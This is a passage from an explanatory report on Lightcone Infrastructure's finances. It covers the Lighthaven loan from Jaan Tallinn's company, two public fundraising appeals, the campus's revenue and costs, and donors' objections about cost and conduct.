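The interest is $1 million a year, or 5% of the loan. Habryka still put the mortgage at $20 million in late 2024, so Lightcone had apparently repaid none of the principal. The terms are good, since he expected to pay about $70,000 a year to borrow against a neighbouring building worth around $1 million, which suggests a commercial rate of at least 7%. At that rate, interest on the Lighthaven loan would be $1.4 million a year, so Lightcone may be saving about $400,000 a year on top of Tallinn's grants.

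Lightcone postponed one of these payments, but Habryka's two fundraising posts differ on which one. In late 2024 he wrote that Lightcone had moved a payment from early November to March 2025. In a footnote to the 2025 post, he wrote that it had deferred a payment from 2023 to 2024. The footnote is probably wrong, because according to the post's main text Lightcone paid 2024's interest in 2025, and Habryka wrote the earlier account within weeks of the original due date. He also said that grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism projects, made the payment possible in the middle of 2025, so Lightcone may have paid later than March.

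Including the regular payment, Lightcone paid Tallinn's company $2 million in 2025, about three times the most it could receive from SFF's 2025 recommendation after the withholding. SFF grants funded by Tallinn helped pay interest to his own company. Other donors' gifts also helped cover the deferred payment.

Tallinn is probably not making money from Lightcone overall. He has $20 million tied up in a building at a modest return. Habryka thought most buyers would turn the building back into a hotel and value it at about $15 million. A forced sale at that price would cost Tallinn $5 million, equal to five years of interest, so he has a financial reason to be patient when Lightcone is short of money.

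Tallinn's two roles create a conflict of interest. He has the final say over SFF's grants, and any grant that keeps Lightcone solvent also protects his loan. If he withdrew, Lightcone could lose its main institutional donor and a lenient lender at the same time. Habryka has said he would start selling Lighthaven if fundraising failed. Slimrock would then have first claim on the proceeds, and if the campus sold for $15 million, none of the proceeds would be left to keep LessWrong running. Lightcone would still have the neighbouring building, which it owned outright in late 2024.

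## Public fundraisers, individual donors and venue income

Lightcone came to depend on individual donors in 2023, as its large funders were leaving. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, who co-founded the payment networks Ripple and Stellar, gave $1 million each that year. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, gave $100,000, and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. Together, these gifts would have covered about 70% of the $3 million a year to which Lightcone was cutting its spending.

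The staff subsidised Lightcone too. Lightcone normally tries to pay about 70% of what its employees could earn in industry, so when it halved salaries in 2024, the staff earned about a third of their market pay. Habryka's gift of $300,000 came from cryptocurrency that had risen in value. He could not have saved that much from his Lightcone salary, which he thinks averaged around $70,000 a year. Lightcone could not count on any of this happening again, so in late 2024 Habryka asked the public for money.

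### Two public appeals

| | First appeal | Second appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | late 2024 | December 2025 |
| Cash in the bank | about $200,000 | less than a month's spending |
| Target | $3 million | $3 million |
| Closure or deep cuts likely below | $2 million | $1.4 million |
| Raised | over $2.1 million when it closed | at least $1.46 million |

The first target was high because it had to cover two $1 million interest payments on Lighthaven. Habryka told donors that the first million would keep Lightcone going until May 2025, the second until November and the third until the end of the year. A donor who goes by Drethelin made the first donation, of $150,000, and Lightcone named a campus garden after them. Smaller donors could have a bench with a plaque, but so many wanted one that Lightcone ran short of benches and doubled the price to $2,000.

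When the appeal closed on 19 January 2025, Habryka expected another $100,000 to $200,000 later, which would still have left the appeal well short of its target. Grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in the middle of the year covered the shortfall. Habryka did not give the size of the EA Infrastructure Fund's grant in his account, but Lightcone received about $3.1 million in donations over the year, so everything that came in after the appeal, including both grants, totalled about $1 million.

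In 2024 Habryka had written that Lightcone never applied to the EA Infrastructure Fund because he helped run its sister fund, the Long Term Future Fund, and applying would create a conflict of interest. He doesn't expect a second grant because the fund was becoming part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he thought its new leaders would worry more that an association with Lightcone might hurt their reputation.

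Lightcone had no late interest to cover at the time of the second appeal, so it needed only about $2 million to carry on as before. With $1.4 million, it could have survived by mortgaging the building next door, which would have reduced Lighthaven's income by $30,000 to $50,000 a year on top of the interest. If Lightcone raised less than that and had no firm promises of more, Habryka expected to shut it down and start selling Lighthaven. Scott Alexander promoted the appeal in *Open Thread 413*, describing Lightcone as the group behind "many of the rationalist community resources you enjoy".

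Lightcone doesn't seem to have published a final total. *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, the appeal's donation page, showed $1,457,155 in June 2026 and $1,458,355 from 69 supporters by August. The true total is probably higher, because Habryka invited donors to arrange large gifts of cryptocurrency or unusual assets with him directly, and British donors who wanted tax relief had to give through other charities. SFF's 12.5% match on the published figure alone would add about $182,000, for a total of $1.64 million. Lightcone therefore passed its survival threshold, but it may not have reached $2 million. It had not listed a newer appeal by August, though it opened both earlier appeals near the end of the year.

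The 69 supporters gave an average of about $21,000 each, so Lightcone still relies on a small number of people who can afford large gifts. Their giving changes from year to year. One donor gave $100,000 in the year of the first appeal but nothing to the second, because they had little enthusiasm for Lightcone's conferences, its publicity work on AI, or the website it built for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party. One couple doubled their gift to $100,000, mainly because less of their wealth was in private companies. Six gifts of $100,000 equal the difference between $1.4 million and $2 million.

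Habryka tentatively wants employees of the leading AI companies to supply no more than about 40% of Lightcone's funding. He thinks people in one social circle tend to share opinions, so these donors might all stop giving if Lightcone disagreed with them. He makes an exception for Google DeepMind's safety staff, whom he considers more independent.

### What Lighthaven earns and costs

The figures below are in millions of dollars. A dash means that Habryka's fundraising posts gave no comparable figure.

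| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthaven's revenue | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 to 3.4 |
| Lighthaven's running costs | 1.6 | 2.6 | – |
| Interest for the year | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Lighthaven's shortfall** | **0.8** | **0.4** | – |
| Net cost of LessWrong and other projects | – | 1.7 | – |
| Late interest from 2024 | – | 1.0 | 0 |
| **Needed from donors** | – | **3.1** | **about 2** |

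Lighthaven earned enough to cover its running costs in both 2024 and 2025, but not enough to cover the interest too. Habryka has tended to underestimate both its revenue and its costs. For 2024 he forecast revenue of $1 million and running costs of $800,000, and both turned out $800,000 higher. For 2025 he expected the campus to break even, but revenue was $600,000 above his forecast and running costs were $1 million above it. From 2024 to 2025, revenue rose by $1.4 million but the shortfall fell by only $400,000, so each extra dollar of revenue reduced what donors had to pay by less than 30 cents on average.

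About $300,000 of the 2025 costs was property tax. Lightcone has applied for an exemption. If the exemption is granted, Lightcone would get back the tax it paid while waiting, which would cut the 2025 shortfall to about $100,000.

The largest risk to the 2026 forecast was the loss of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that was moving to its own building. MATS used the campus for five months in 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of Lighthaven's revenue. Without any of that business, Lighthaven would need $1.3 million to $1.4 million of new bookings to meet the forecast. MATS paid less per day than almost any other client, so Habryka thought its departure would raise revenue in the long run, but he doubted Lighthaven could fully replace it within 2026. He said that with so many empty dates to fill, a $100,000 rental would often be worth as much to Lightcone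 as a $70,000 donation. By June 2026, according to a post on LessWrong, Lighthaven was projecting $3.5 million for the year but had few bookings for the autumn.

Lightcone could also charge its clients more. In 2024 it asked many organisations it knew for the highest price they would pay, estimated what their event would cost to host, and charged the midpoint between the two. An event that cost $100,000 to host and was worth $200,000 to the client was priced at $150,000. One potential donor called this gentlemanly and suggested that an organisation close to bankruptcy should charge regular clients nearly their maximum. Habryka agreed that the rule was generous. He had already moved to more ordinary negotiation and planned to raise prices, but wasn't sure that harder bargaining had won Lightcone a larger share of the difference between cost and value.

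He also uses this pricing rule to argue that Lighthaven deserves donations. Some clients said their events were worth about twice what they cost to host, which is a third more than the midpoint price. If that held for all $3.1 million of expected event revenue in 2025, the events were worth about $4.1 million to clients, more than the $3.6 million Lighthaven cost. The estimate could be too low, because clients had a reason to understate the most they would pay. But it applies some clients' answers to all of them, and the value to clients matters to a donor only if the donor would also have given those clients money.

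Lightcone's own events made little difference to the budget. In 2025 LessOnline, its annual conference for bloggers, made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000. Inkhaven, a month in which 41 residents each had to publish a post every day, cost Lightcone about $50,000, mostly in rent it could have charged someone else.

LessWrong has no similar way to earn money. Habryka estimated that advertising on its 20 million yearly page views would bring in about $40,000, while the site costs more than $1 million a year.

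### How much good another dollar does

Habryka's main argument for donating is that Lightcone's funders left for reasons other than cost-effectiveness. Small donors usually find that large foundations have already funded the best projects. He considers Lightcone an exception because the people who evaluate such projects rate it highly, but most of their institutions can't fund it.

He supports this with deliberately rough estimates. One compares *AI 2027*, the scenario whose website Lightcone designed, with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which has a budget of about $15 million. Readers had spent about 745,000 hours on the *AI 2027* site by late 2025, against 579,000 hours of engagement in 80,000 Hours' latest impact report. Habryka infers that the project was worth at least $15 million and gives Lightcone 30% of the credit, or $4.5 million, which is more than twice what it needed from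 donors for 2026. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, puts Lightcone's share closer to 15%. That would reduce the value to $2.25 million, only slightly more than Lightcone needed from donors that year. The comparison also assumes that an hour on either site does equal good, and Habryka thinks it isn't obvious that *AI 2027* did good at all.

Estimates like this measure the average value of past spending, but a new donor needs to know what an additional dollar would achieve. Eli Rose, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker, guessed in 2024 that LessWrong's returns diminish three to ten times more steeply than those of many other grantees, and called this "a very made-up number". Rose thought staff pay cuts suggested that Lightcone could still use more money well, but found some projects on Habryka's wish list less convincing.

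A donor made a similar point about LessWrong's new features, some of which seemed to clutter the page. Habryka replied that the site would probably die slowly within three or four years if development slowed sharply. The original LessWrong had declined even though moderators kept it running, and he blamed this partly on its failure to adapt to mobile phones. He also posted screenshots to show that the page had become simpler. The donor became more optimistic about paying for further work.

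Habryka added that Lightcone had little room to shrink. Of the $3 million it needed for 2025, $2 million would go to interest. Even if he dismissed all the specialist software engineers and a third of the core team, he could cut spending by only about 20%. This answers Rose's objection as it applies to donations that keep Lightcone open, since they help preserve everything it does, but it is a weaker answer for donations beyond that. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who gave $3,000, thought that once Lightcone had the roughly $3 million it needed to avoid serious downsizing, further money would probably do more good elsewhere.

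Another donor used invented numbers to argue that Lightcone is best for people who want to support AI safety but don't know which approach will work. If there are ten kinds of AI safety work and Lightcone makes each of them 20% better, a donation to Lightcone is worth twice as much as one to an average project. But if good policy work is worth five times the average, a donor who can identify it should fund it directly.

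### Objections about cost and conduct

In 2024 a prospective donor divided the $1.4 million budget for core staff by six people, got about $230,000 each, and asked whether Lightcone had considered halving salaries. Habryka replied that Lightcone had already halved them for most of the year. The $230,000 also included payroll taxes, insurance, food and office space. At normal rates the average salary was about $190,000 and the median about $160,000.

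Another donor gave $200 but found the cost hard to accept. The donor had calculated that the request came to about $1,000 a year per active LessWrong user, whereas the Something Awful forums charged a one-time fee of $10 to $25. Habryka explained that his graphs had understated the audience. LessWrong had about 10,000 logged-in users a month and about 230,000 monthly visitors in total. If $2 million a year went to the site, as the donor assumed, that would be $200 per logged-in user or about $9 per visitor.

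A month before the second appeal, Mikhail Samin, a past donor who was then a resident at Inkhaven, made a broader case against giving in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* (Samin, 2025). He thought running and moderating a website shouldn't take many hundreds of thousands of dollars. Habryka replied that even a skeleton crew would cost about $300,000, and that most of Lightcone's spending by then went to LessWrong.

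Lightcone's 2025 budget gives a rough estimate of what LessWrong cost. Habryka guessed that 65% of the core team's time would go to LessWrong, which comes to $910,000. Hosting and software subscriptions add $120,000, and other software and accounting staff could add as much as $330,000 more. The total is roughly $1 million to $1.4 million, at least three times what a skeleton crew would cost. That is half to two-thirds of what Lightcone needs from donors in an ordinary year, but less than half of what it needed in 2025, when it had to make an extra interest payment.

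Some of the extra money pays for moderation. New content submitted to LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, and much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated writing. Some pays for development, including a rebuild of the site's code that took about eight months of staff time, or around $150,000 at Lightcone's average cost per core employee. Habryka said the rebuild made the site faster but was controversial among his staff. Samin is right that LessWrong could run on much less, though it would have fewer people to moderate and improve it.

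Samin also objected to Lighthaven's clients. The campus had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke, and Habryka had told Samin he would let AI companies recruit there, perhaps at a higher price. Some of Samin's friends regretted their donations when they heard this. Habryka confirmed the policy in a comment but said he might charge three or four times the normal rate or more, so that the company would almost certainly lose more than it gained. A company that knew it would lose on the deal would be unlikely to pay. A stronger argument would be that the money would help Lightcone more than the event would help the company, though donors who don't want Lighthaven to help AI companies at any price could still object.

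Samin's remaining complaint was about a private conversation. He had told Habryka about another organisation's plans, hoping the two would cooperate, and afterwards asked him to use the information only for that purpose. Samin says Habryka refused a week later and said he had already told some people. Habryka replied that the request went far beyond secrecy, because it would have stopped him from acting against the organisation's interests, and that he would have refused if asked beforehand. He also said he had treated the information as sensitive. The dispute matters a good deal to anyone thinking of confiding in Habryka, but it is weak evidence about whether Lightcone spends donations well.

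### Funding one project and not the others

Several donors wanted to support only part of Lightcone but disagreed about which part. One would have recommended Lighthaven without reservation but doubted that LessWrong was any better than a collection of separate blogs. Samin was more willing to support the website than the campus. A commenter on his post suggested that Lightcone accept donations earmarked for LessWrong. Habryka had told an earlier donor that he saw no real way to separate the projects, because the same small team works on all of them and he moves people to whatever seems most important.

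Earmarking donations would probably have little effect on Lightcone's spending. If donors had reserved $1 million for LessWrong in 2025, Lightcone could have spent it there and used its unrestricted gifts for Lighthaven's interest payments, leaving both budgets unchanged. Earmarking would change spending only if donors reserved more than Lightcone already planned to spend on LessWrong.

Splitting Lightcone into separate organisations would let donors choose which one to fund and would protect LessWrong from financial losses at the Lighthaven campus. But Lighthaven would then have to find its own donors whenever rent did not cover the interest, and the two organisations would have to divide a core team of about six or seven people. LessWrong would also lose its claim on any future profits from Lighthaven, which Habryka hoped in 2024 would eventually help pay for Lightcone's other work.
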